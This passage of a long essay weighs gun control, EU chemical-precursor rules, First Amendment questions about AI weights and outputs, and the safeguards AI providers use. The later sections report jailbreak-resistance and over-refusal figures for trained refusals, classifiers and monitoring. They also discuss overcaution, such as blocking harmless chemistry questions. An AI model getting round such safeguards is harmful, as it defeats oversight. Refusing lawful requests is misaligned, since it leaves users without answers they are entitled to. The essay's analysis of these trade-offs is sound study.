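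The statistics used to support gun control also have problems. LaFollette cites a finding that for each person killed in self-defence with a gun kept at home, such guns were involved in nearly 43 other deaths. Huemer points out that 37 of those 43 deaths were suicides, and that owners normally scare attackers off without killing them, so counting deaths misses most of the benefit.

Both philosophers also have to consider substitution, since a ban might accomplish little if attackers who can't get guns use knives instead. LaFollette replies that guns are more lethal than other weapons, by a ratio that some researchers put at five to one and none put below two to one. Even if a ban made every would-be gunman use another weapon and the number of attacks stayed the same, it would prevent half of the deaths at the lower ratio and four-fifths at the higher one. LaFollette also argues that fewer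 legal sales mean fewer guns to steal and higher black-market prices, leaving many teenagers unable to get guns.

A ban also forces lawful owners to find a substitute. Huemer cites crime surveys in which people who defended themselves with a gun were less likely to be injured than people who did anything else. When a weapon is harder to replace, banning it hinders criminals more, but it also does more harm to people who would have used the weapon well. This is true of dual-use things generally, so a restriction isn't necessarily worth having just because it deprives attackers of something.

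LaFollette's evidence for the overall effect of guns is a correlation of 0.84 across countries between handgun ownership and murder rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huemer objects that such comparisons use few countries and ignore other differences between them, and that within the United States, areas with more guns tend to have less crime. He later judges the evidence inconclusive on most questions in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (Huemer, 2019). The disagreement therefore depends largely on the burden of proof. LaFollette would act on the best evidence available, while Huemer thinks that uncertain benefits can't justify infringing a right.

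### Burdening some people for what others do

Huemer's main argument against gun bans would hold even if a ban saved lives overall. In his example, a killer breaks into a house, and the victim reaches for the gun by the bed. An accomplice grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. The accomplice has done something almost as bad as murder. Huemer argues that a government that bans guns does much the same to some of its citizens, because it can foresee that some people will die for lack of a gun. Most people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save several others. So to be justified, a ban would have to save many times as many people as die because of it.

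McMahan (2015), in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, objects that the accomplice disarms only the victim, whereas a ban aims to disarm the attacker as well. He gives the example of prisoners, who may not have weapons even though they live among violent people and guards can't always reach them in time. They have not forfeited the right to defend themselves against wrongful attack, but hardly anyone thinks they should have guns, because they are safer relying on guards than they would be with guns and no guards. McMahan concludes that the right of self-defence derives from a more basic right to physical security, which a ban doesn't violate if it makes each person more secure. Dixon (2011), in *Handguns, Philosophers, and the Right to Self-Defense*, argues along the same lines and adds that the right to life of handgun crime victims also has to count.

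Huemer replies that a ban might make people safer on average without making each of them safer. He describes a woman whose violent former husband outweighs her by 70 pounds and whom the police can't or won't protect. Disarming both of them leaves her at his mercy. As for the victims Dixon discusses, Huemer holds that a government must avoid violating rights itself before it tries to stop other people from violating them.

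Crummett and Swenson (2019), in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, accept that gun control would make some people less safe but deny that this is enough to rule it out. They borrow a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pushing a sixth person off a footbridge would stop it. All six are inside suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Each of them has a five-in-six chance of living if you push and a one-in-six chance if you don't. Somebody who cared about each of the six would push. Crummett and Swenson argue that a government may likewise adopt a gun law that, as far as it can tell, improves everyone's chances.

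Huemer gives a counterexample to this kind of reasoning. To prevent a deadly riot, a sheriff frames an innocent person by faking evidence against the owner of a certain number plate, without knowing who that is. This ignorance doesn't seem to excuse the sheriff. One difference is that the sheriff's plan works only if an innocent person suffers, while a gun ban can work without anyone being murdered. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, and the plan in the footbridge case also works only if an innocent person suffers.

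The policy implications are easier to agree on. Once a woman shows an official that her former husband has threatened her, the state can't justify refusing her a gun by claiming not to know that she in particular is at risk. Crummett and Swenson accept that a restrictive law would need an exemption that the philosopher David DeGrazia defends. Hsiao, a critic, describes DeGrazia's policy as allowing handguns only to people who have a special need for protection and have passed a rigorous safety course. The philosopher Lester Hunt opposes gun control but doesn't object to laws against selling guns to children or criminals, according to a review in Mises Wire. The best objection to burdening lawful owners for what others do therefore counts against blanket bans but is compatible with rules that distinguish between buyers.

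### Measures short of a ban

States use several measures to control dangerous objects, and they often combine them.

| Measure | How it works | Burden on lawful users | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody, or nobody outside certain trades, may have the object | They lose the use of it | People who steal it, smuggle it or make it |
| Licence | An official approves the buyer in advance | Fees, delay and having to explain a need | People who lie, or turn to crime later |
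| Background check | The seller turns away anyone with a disqualifying record | Small for most, heavy for people with old convictions | First offenders |
| Register | The seller records who bought what | Some loss of privacy | People who don't mind being caught |
| Safe storage | The owner must keep the object locked up | Cost, and slower access in an emergency | The owner |
| Liability | The owner pays for harm done with the object | Insurance premiums | People with nothing to lose, and harms too large for anyone to pay for |

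The European Union uses most of these measures for explosives precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that someone could also turn into a bomb. The European Commission lists several terrorist attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. In response, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) treats buyers differently according to who they are.

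Members of the public may not buy, keep or use the most dangerous explosives precursors above set concentrations. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* explains that some of these chemicals still work for ordinary purposes when diluted but are much less likely to be used in a bomb. A member state may license individuals for stronger versions, up to a second, higher limit. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal convictions elsewhere in the EU. A licence lasts at most three years. The authority can revoke it early, and the applicant can appeal.

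Businesses and farmers don't need a licence. Instead, the seller asks for proof of identity, the customer's trade and registration details, and the intended use, then checks whether that use fits the trade. A hairdresser who ordered a chemical for blasting rock would fail this check. For regular customers with ordinary orders, a yearly check is enough. The seller keeps the records for 18 months and must report a suspicious order within 24 hours, even after refusing it. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours.

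For businesses, this is Mill's register with two additions: the seller judges the stated purpose, and the authorities may hear about a suspicious buyer before any crime. For the public, it is closer to the certificate that Mill rejected. The stricter rule is easier to defend for bombs than for rat poison, because a bomber can kill many people at once and may not care about being caught, while few householders need the concentrated product. It is less certain how well the rules work. The EU already had a regulation on explosives precursors from 2013, so the attacks on the Commission's list happened in spite of it, and nobody can count how many bombs, if any, it prevented. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, the Commission has been preparing a revision to fix shortcomings found in an evaluation, and may extend the rules to other high-risk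 chemicals.

Lawmakers are applying similar ideas to chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules in November by 85 votes to 4. Suppliers of more than certain quantities of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register, and online marketplaces would have to check that sellers are authorised before listing their products.

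LaFollette proposes making handgun owners pay for any harm their guns cause, even if they were careful, as owners of dynamite already must. If a thief stole Jones's gun and shot someone with it, Jones would owe the victim compensation. Owners could buy insurance, as drivers do, and the state might require it. Owners would then have a reason to lock up their guns, and no official would have to decide who deserves one. But blameless people would also have to pay for a thief's crime, which LaFollette concedes is unattractive. American courts have been reluctant to go nearly as far with manufacturers. Eggen and Culhane, in *Gun Torts*, found that victims' lawsuits against gun makers had failed with rare exceptions, whether they alleged negligence, a defective product or an abnormally dangerous activity.

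### Why objects get less protection than speech

European law requires shopkeepers to ask some customers why they want a chemical, but most people would be appalled if booksellers had to ask why a customer wanted a chemistry textbook. The usual explanations for the difference are that objects cause harm more directly than books do, that they carry no argument, and that the authorities can track them.

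How directly something can cause harm only partly explains why people treat dangerous objects differently from information. A loaded gun worries people more than a book about guns because someone can decide to fire it and do so in a second or two, while a reader still has to find materials, learn skills and avoid getting caught. But governments also restrict precursor chemicals much more than bomb recipes, even though an attacker needs both to cause an explosion. Directness is an even worse guide for software, because a program that breaks into computers is text that anyone can copy, yet it can do its damage as soon as someone runs it.

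A better reason for treating dangerous objects differently from speech is that objects carry no argument. When the state takes away someone's poison, that person can still believe and say anything they like about poisoning, so Scanlon's original case for protecting persuasion doesn't apply. LaFollette's contrast between speech as part of a good life and guns as a mere means leads to a similar conclusion. However, this distinction between reasons and means doesn't match the one between words and things. A safe's combination carries no more argument than a crowbar does. A printing press carries no argument either, but a government that rationed presses would soon control opinion. The same computer file may be both a working tool and something that researchers need to read and discuss. Whether the law should treat AI models more like the press or more like the crowbar is a separate dispute.

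Most of the measures in the table rely on tracking, which is more a question of what enforcement can achieve than of principle. A bottle of poison is in one place at a time, so the seller can check the buyer before handing it over, and the police can take it back if the buyer loses a licence. Even theft has limited effects, because each stolen gun arms only one more person, and its owner may notice and report the loss.

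None of this holds for something that people can copy for free. A thief who copies a file leaves the original behind, so the owner may never find out. Anyone with a copy can make a thousand more without needing a seller, and there is no scarcity to push up the black-market price. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes guns that people make at home from digital blueprints as "unknown and untraceable from the outset".

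Vetting the first recipients helps less than it does with poison. Suppose that a state licenses 1,000 trustworthy people to hold a dangerous item, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it leak in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one during the year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a careless licence holder let a file of model weights leak, everyone who wanted a copy could get one, and revoking the licence would come too late to prevent that. A leak of poison would probably put only one bottle into the wrong hands.

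Controls on objects can still work if the owner of a copyable object never releases it, so an AI company that hosts its model and checks users can keep something like Mill's register. Controls can also work on things that remain scarce. Someone who has downloaded a bomb recipe, for example, still has to buy the chemicals from a seller who must ask what they are for.

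## Whether model outputs and weights count as speech

American courts review a law against publishing pamphlets much more strictly than a law against selling crowbars, because the First Amendment covers publishing. A law that singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint usually faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A law that burdens speech only as a side effect usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is substantially related to an important interest. If the First Amendment doesn't apply, almost any sensible reason is enough to justify a law.

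A lot therefore depends on whether the First Amendment covers AI models, although a speaker can still lose a case even if it applies. The question has to be answered separately for weights and outputs, because computers run the weights while people read the outputs.

### Computer code in American courts

The closest precedents for weights are software cases. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), itself a software case, Judge Krause reviewed three earlier ones.

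In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. Before a computer can run source code, another program must translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that operate the machine. The State Department refused permission, so Bernstein sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code is expressive when cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and review each other's work. The panel gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was a "building tool", even if academics could learn from it.

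The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein*, often summarised as "code is speech", has no legal force. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code on a website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers can use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The judges thought a court should consider what the code does only when it applies intermediate scrutiny, and they sent the case back without deciding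 whether the export rules would pass that test.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that whether code is speech depends on whom the programmer is communicating with. Under its ruling, commands to a computer are never speech, a program that a customer only runs may or may not be, and code that one programmer shows another is, even if it is object code. The defendant still lost, because the law against such programs survived intermediate scrutiny. It was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs, not at anything programmers might learn from it.

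Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who lacks a gun manufacturer's licence. Like the European rules on bomb chemicals, the law distinguishes between recipients. The company sued over the law, and it now screens visitors to its website and turns away unlicensed New Jersey residents.

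Defense Distributed lost in February 2026. Writing for the Third Circuit, Krause held that the First Amendment covers code only when the use that a law burdens involves communicating ideas. It doesn't cover code whose purpose and use are purely functional, so a state can ban the distribution of ransomware. Judges must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything. Defense Distributed's files ranged from printer-ready designs to plain text about gun laws, and its complaint never explained what each kind of file expressed. The company had declined the lower court's invitation to add those details.

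The decision is therefore narrower than a ruling that gun files aren't speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes it as improving technology companies' chances of protection, because the court accepted that the First Amendment can cover code. The decision binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond, then filed a response on 25 November after the justices requested one. It shows no decision yet.

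### Weights as machine instructions

Rozenshtein was replying to civil-society organisations and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla. They had relied on the code cases to warn the US government that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein thinks those cases support the opposite conclusion. Courts treated source code as speech because people use it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody uses weights that way. Rozenshtein illustrates the difference by printing a toy model's source code beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are rows of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret by reading. People distribute weights so that a computer can run them, which makes weights more like object code, a category *Bernstein* left out.

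One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers take models apart, test them and publish what they learn. The law professor Orin Kerr answered a similar argument in 2000, when criticising *Junger*. Giving someone a new kind of padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Robbing a bank is likewise an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank. If an object counted as expression whenever people could learn about it by handling it, every object would count. Krause adopted this objection in the gun case.

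Kerr's objection defeats the claim that weights are speech merely because people can study them. The researcher's paper about the weights is still fully protected, and much of the software probably is too. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't cover weights but probably does cover the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write in readable text and teach in university courses. A law against releasing weights would therefore be easier to defend if it left developers free to publish their methods.

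Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, a court would have to treat the release as partly expressive. A ban could also interfere with people's right to use a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would burden players even though nobody reads the game's object code. But most people use models through a company's servers and never need the weights.

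Supporters of open models base their case on what the weights contain. In *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), written for the European think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso argues that models communicate ideas because they encode patterns and knowledge from their training data. Warso compares publishing a model to publishing a book on how to set up a biology laboratory. A few readers might use the laboratory to make something dangerous, but that wouldn't justify banning the book. The comparison works well for intent, since in both cases someone else has to choose to do harm, but it is weaker on effort. A reader has to build the laboratory, while a downloaded model works as soon as someone has the hardware to run it.

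Paradis makes the more detailed legal case. A language model's training data consists of speech, and people decide what to include and how much it should count. Courts protect an editor's selection of other people's writing, so Paradis thinks they should also protect the model that results from such a selection. Paradis argues that it shouldn't matter that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. On this view, laws about the size, development or release of language models need to survive strict scrutiny.

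A compact disc can carry speech as data that people can't read, but it plays back the recording its maker put there, while a model produces answers that nobody chose. Paradis replies that existing law doesn't require a discrete message, and gives music as an example. A stronger argument is that developers select the training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC, and the Chinese Communist Party has released a chatbot to represent Xi Jinping's political philosophy. It would be alarming if the US government could ban the Fox News model on the grounds that weights are only numbers.

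Even if Rozenshtein is right, the government probably couldn't ban model weights for their politics. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), as Krause reads it, the Supreme Court treated data about doctors' prescriptions as a mere commodity and still struck down a law restricting its sale, because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. A political ban on weights would have the same problem. The dispute is therefore mainly about laws that restrict models for what they can do, such as breaking into computers, and Rozenshtein and Kerr have the better argument about those laws.

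### Whose speech an answer would be

Outputs look much more like speech, since they consist of words, pictures and sounds that people understand. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that this resemblance is misleading, because protected speech needs a speaker who has First Amendment rights. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, considers four candidates:

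- **The model.** The Constitution gives speech rights to people within US jurisdiction. Software has none, and neither do most foreigners abroad.
- **The developer.** Developers build a model to express almost anything, including opinions they would reject, and they can't predict what it will say. If enough people ask a model for its favourite number, most of the possible answers will not be the developer's favourite.
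- **The user.** People ask a question to hear something they haven't already thought of. When one person asks another a question, the answer isn't the asker's speech.
- **The company.** A corporation has speech rights only because the people in it do. If an answer is no person's speech, a company's ownership of the model doesn't turn it into protected speech.

Salib thinks laws that prevent AI-assisted attacks will have to limit what models answer, and worries that the most effective ones would have difficulty passing strict scrutiny.

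The argument about developers is less convincing for some outputs than for others. A developer doesn't choose each sentence in a model's account of the French Revolution, but it does decide that the model should refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. A refusal may therefore be closer to the developer's own speech than an answer is. If so, a law that forced a developer to answer might infringe its rights more clearly than one that stopped it from answering.

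In other cases, the output plainly becomes the user's speech. Someone who has a model draft a letter to a newspaper, approves the text and signs it has expressed an opinion. Mark and Scher think courts will generally treat a model as a tool for human expression, even when the result isn't quite what the user had in mind. This view fits the letter much better than it fits a factual question, where the user has nothing to express beyond curiosity.

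When someone asks a model a factual question, the stronger argument for protecting the answer rests on the rights of the person asking. In "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that outputs may be protected through the rights of a model's creators, but that its users' rights to speak and to listen are probably more important. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a rule that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision relied on the First Amendment rights of the people expecting the mail, because the foreign authors had none to assert. Mark and Scher report that Volokh also says the law protects the words of the dead for the same reason.

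Mark and Scher object that hearing something doesn't make it speech, since a falling tree makes a noise whether or not anyone is listening. The analogy is weak because a model, unlike a tree, can answer questions such as how a vaccine works. Salib has a better reply, which accepts that users have a First Amendment interest in hearing outputs but holds that it gets weaker protection when the speaker has no rights. On this view, a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason would be enough to justify a restriction, but the government would have to meet intermediate scrutiny when people use outputs as tools for their own speech.

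The wording of the weaker test recalls *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Courts defer to the government much more on who may enter the country than on what citizens may read at home. A model's answer seems closer to the mail in *Lamont* than to a visitor at the border, which favours the position of Volokh and his colleagues.

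The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supports broad protection, warns that without it a government could ban chatbots that criticise the government. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise prefers treating outputs as speech to letting officials decide which outputs to allow. Salib's test should stop an open ban on criticism, since silencing critics isn't a legitimate aim. But a government could satisfy it much more easily with a pretext, such as a claim that the chatbot endangers national security.

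The two sides are closer on the most dangerous instructions. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for laws aimed at language models, accepts that existing law would support bans on generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for contract killing. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. If that ban is constitutional, a narrow ban on explaining how to make a biological weapon probably is too. Even Volokh would let governments restrict crime-facilitating speech this extreme.

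The disagreement matters more for broad rules. A company can set its safety classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice called a safety margin. A law that required a safety margin would deliberately stop people from getting lawful information, and under strict scrutiny the state would have to show that no narrower law would achieve its purpose. Salib's weaker tests would give legislators more freedom.

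### Rulings since 2025

The first major American case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother who blamed a chatbot for the death of her 14-year-old son. The company compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. In May 2025 the federal judge ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed.

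Garcia's lawyers relied partly on an old case about a talking cat called Blackie. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the judges refused to consider whether a city had violated Blackie's freedom of speech, since a cat isn't a person, and added that he could speak for himself anyway. The ruling supports Salib's point that the speaker must have rights, but it doesn't settle what Blackie's audience could have claimed.

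Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, with support from the free-speech group FIRE, but the parties settled before an appeals court ruled on the question. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court decision suggesting that outputs could be expressive speech.

Several cases from 2026 come closer to testing a government ban or a company's liability. A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August bans companies from letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law as a content-based and overbroad restriction on speech. The trial judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while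 the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Neither court has made a final decision on whether the images are protected speech. But the case shows that a speech claim can block a law on model outputs for months, even when the state's aim is to protect people from sexual abuse.

A Florida case is closer to the problem of dual-use answers. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

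A company that claims its model's outputs as its own speech will find it harder to disown false ones in a defamation suit. In July a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). As of early December, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether outputs or weights count as speech.

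### Licences, export rules and prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from communicating instead of punishing them afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To get a prior restraint, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Courts rarely find that the government has met this standard, but one did when it barred *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen-bomb article.

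A licensing scheme is also a prior restraint if it applies to speech, but courts will accept one with the right safeguards. The safeguards Mark and Scher list are clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. They think a licence for releasing powerful models or offering hosted access could meet these conditions. A scheme for classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because it would stop scientists from publishing ideas. If weights aren't speech, the First Amendment wouldn't require these safeguards for a licence to release them.

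Some model answers may already need an export licence. US export rules control technical information about weapons and many dual-use goods, and their definitions don't depend on whether a person or a machine produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model gave information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers didn't use jailbreaks. They also didn't build anything to check that the answers were correct, so the tests show that the legal problem exists but not how useful the answers would be to a foreign army.

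The rules exempt published information, but the article gives three reasons why this exemption often won't cover what a model learned from the internet. A model can combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published. The rules on military data recognise only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops and public libraries. And sending a reply to one user is not publishing it.

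If the rules apply, the company offering the model is probably the exporter, and it can face civil penalties even when a user tricked the model. Complying would be difficult because deciding whether information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking every controlled subject would make models much less useful to engineers and students. The article proposes that the government focus on the most sensitive technologies and consider whether foreign models can supply the same information. That seems sensible, since a rule covering everything would mostly burden people with no hostile purpose.

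The proposal also raises Bernstein's complaint again. If an answer is speech, or a user has a right to receive it, requiring a licence before a model may give it looks like a prior restraint. National security might justify that for missile guidance, but hardly for all dual-use technology. Courts have shown some tolerance for such restrictions. Mark and Scher cite an engineer charged with exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. He argued in 2008 that code is speech, but failed to get the indictment dismissed.

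### The mismatch between law and practice

These arguments lead to different conclusions about what a US government could restrict most easily.

| View | Weights | Outputs | Easier to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher | Probably not speech | Probably a person's speech, made with a tool | Weights |
| Salib | Not human expression | Nobody's protected speech, though users have an interest in them | Both |
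| Paradis | Pure speech | Bans on some criminal instructions have legal support | Some outputs |

Mark and Scher's combination seems the most likely to prevail, given the gun-file decision and the precedents on listeners. Under it, a state would have more freedom to restrict weights than answers, yet AI companies mostly restrict answers.

The First Amendment limits governments, not companies, so OpenAI can refuse a question for reasons that courts would strike down if Congress wrote them into law. Refusals are also convenient for companies because they can block one kind of answer and keep selling the rest. A government may be tempted to ask a company for refusals it couldn't order, since the government never has to defend them unless a court finds coercion.

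For open-weight models, the legal position fits the technology fairly well, since users can remove trained refusals but nobody can recall released weights. But a ban on releasing a model takes away everything lawful users could have done with their own copy, while a ban on one nerve-gas procedure takes almost nothing from them. A legislature that chose whichever restriction was easiest to defend in court might therefore choose the one that took more from the public.

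The state might also find the weights harder to restrict than it expected. Regulators would have to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and they test language models largely by reading their answers. Mark and Scher think a court could treat such tests as restrictions on content. The state's best reply would be the argument that succeeded in *Corley*, that it is regulating what the model enables people to do and not the ideas the model conveys.

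Whether outputs and weights legally count as speech doesn't settle whether anyone ought to restrict them. The legal category depends on who is speaking, what American judges have decided before, and whether a government is involved. The moral case depends on how much harm a restriction prevents and how much it burdens other people. Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe gives a poisoner the same help whether it comes from a pamphlet, a model's answer or a file. A doctor who can't get a clear answer about a toxin is worse off even if no court would call the missing answer speech, and a company's legal right to refuse her doesn't show that it should.

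### The European approach

Whether something counts as speech matters less under European law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, then lists the grounds on which a state may limit it, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. The limit must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, which in practice means proportionate to its aim. A European court could accept that publishing weights is expression and still uphold a ban, without deciding whether weights are mainly expressive or functional.

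When someone sues over a model's output, European courts still have to decide whose words it contains. Glyn Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that a Munich court treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers.

Weighing the competing interests openly shows more clearly what is at stake, but it gives speakers less certainty because the result can change with the evidence. Warso concluded in October 2023 that legal limits on releasing open models would be disproportionate because the most serious fears about them were speculative. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview have since made the danger of cyberattacks much more concrete, and a court weighing the same limits today would have to consider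 those tests.

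## How models are stopped from answering, and what it costs users

A company or a court can judge whether a limit on answers is proportionate only if it knows how often the limit stops attackers and how often it stops other users. Anthropic has published figures on both for its Claude models. The figures vary widely, largely because the company has made different choices about what to block.

A provider can stop misuse at three stages. The model may refuse a request, a safety classifier may block the request or the answer, and the provider may later find signs of misuse in its records.

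### Trained refusals

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of how an assistant should reply. Some of these pair a dangerous request with a refusal. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives requests about producing biological or chemical weapons as an example. This training adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to refuse similar requests. No separate program checks the request. The model writes a refusal one piece of text at a time, like any other reply, so a refusal isn't guaranteed.

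Trained refusals now rarely affect honest users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only vetted partners can use it. In tests on sensitive subjects in seven languages, Mythos 5 without a classifier refused 0.03% of harmless requests and responded safely to about 97% of harmful ones.

Trained refusals do much worse against people who are trying to get around them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model that had only its trained refusals on thousands of such attempts, all concerning chemical weapons. The model blocked 14% of them, and over 95% when classifiers were added.

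### Safety classifiers

To build a classifier, Sharma and colleagues first wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many requests and answers of both kinds. The team translated and paraphrased them for variety, added ordinary harmless requests, and trained the classifier to tell allowed content from blocked content. To change the rules, the company edits the constitution and retrains the classifier.

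One classifier checked each request before the model answered. A second checked the answer as the model wrote it, continually updating a score for how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the score passed a threshold the company had chosen, the system cut the answer off. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous answers but also blocks more of the harmless ones.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer such as "twice as much, but slowly" means little without the question. They also split the work into two stages to save computing power. First, a simple formula called a probe calculated a suspicion score from numbers the model had already produced while writing, which added almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a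 larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to reach a verdict.

| | Sharma and colleagues (2025) | Cunningham and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Where the refusal figure comes from | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | A month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
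| Human testing by people trying to bypass it | Over 3,000 hours, on an earlier prototype | Over 1,700 hours |

The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers. The new system saves a lot of compute, but the drop in refusals is smaller than it looks. The 2025 figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and that system covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that rate, the new system cut refusals by about a third.

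The 2025 results also came from two different systems. The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of human testing refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product. The version with the low refusal rate was tested with automated attacks instead. In 2026 a single system refused few requests and also performed well against human testers.

Both papers report refusal rates averaged over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. A classifier could block every question from toxicologists and still have a tiny overall refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably among chemistry questions.

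### Monitoring after the fact

A provider can also search its records for misuse that the other safeguards missed, then close the accounts responsible and retrain its classifiers. This works best against attacks that take many requests, because the requests together may reveal misuse that no single one would. It does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because the search happens after the model has given it.

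Monitoring reduces everyone's privacy. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic with its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log each time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records also benefit honest users by helping the company find and correct wrongful blocks.

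### Where Fable 5 draws the line

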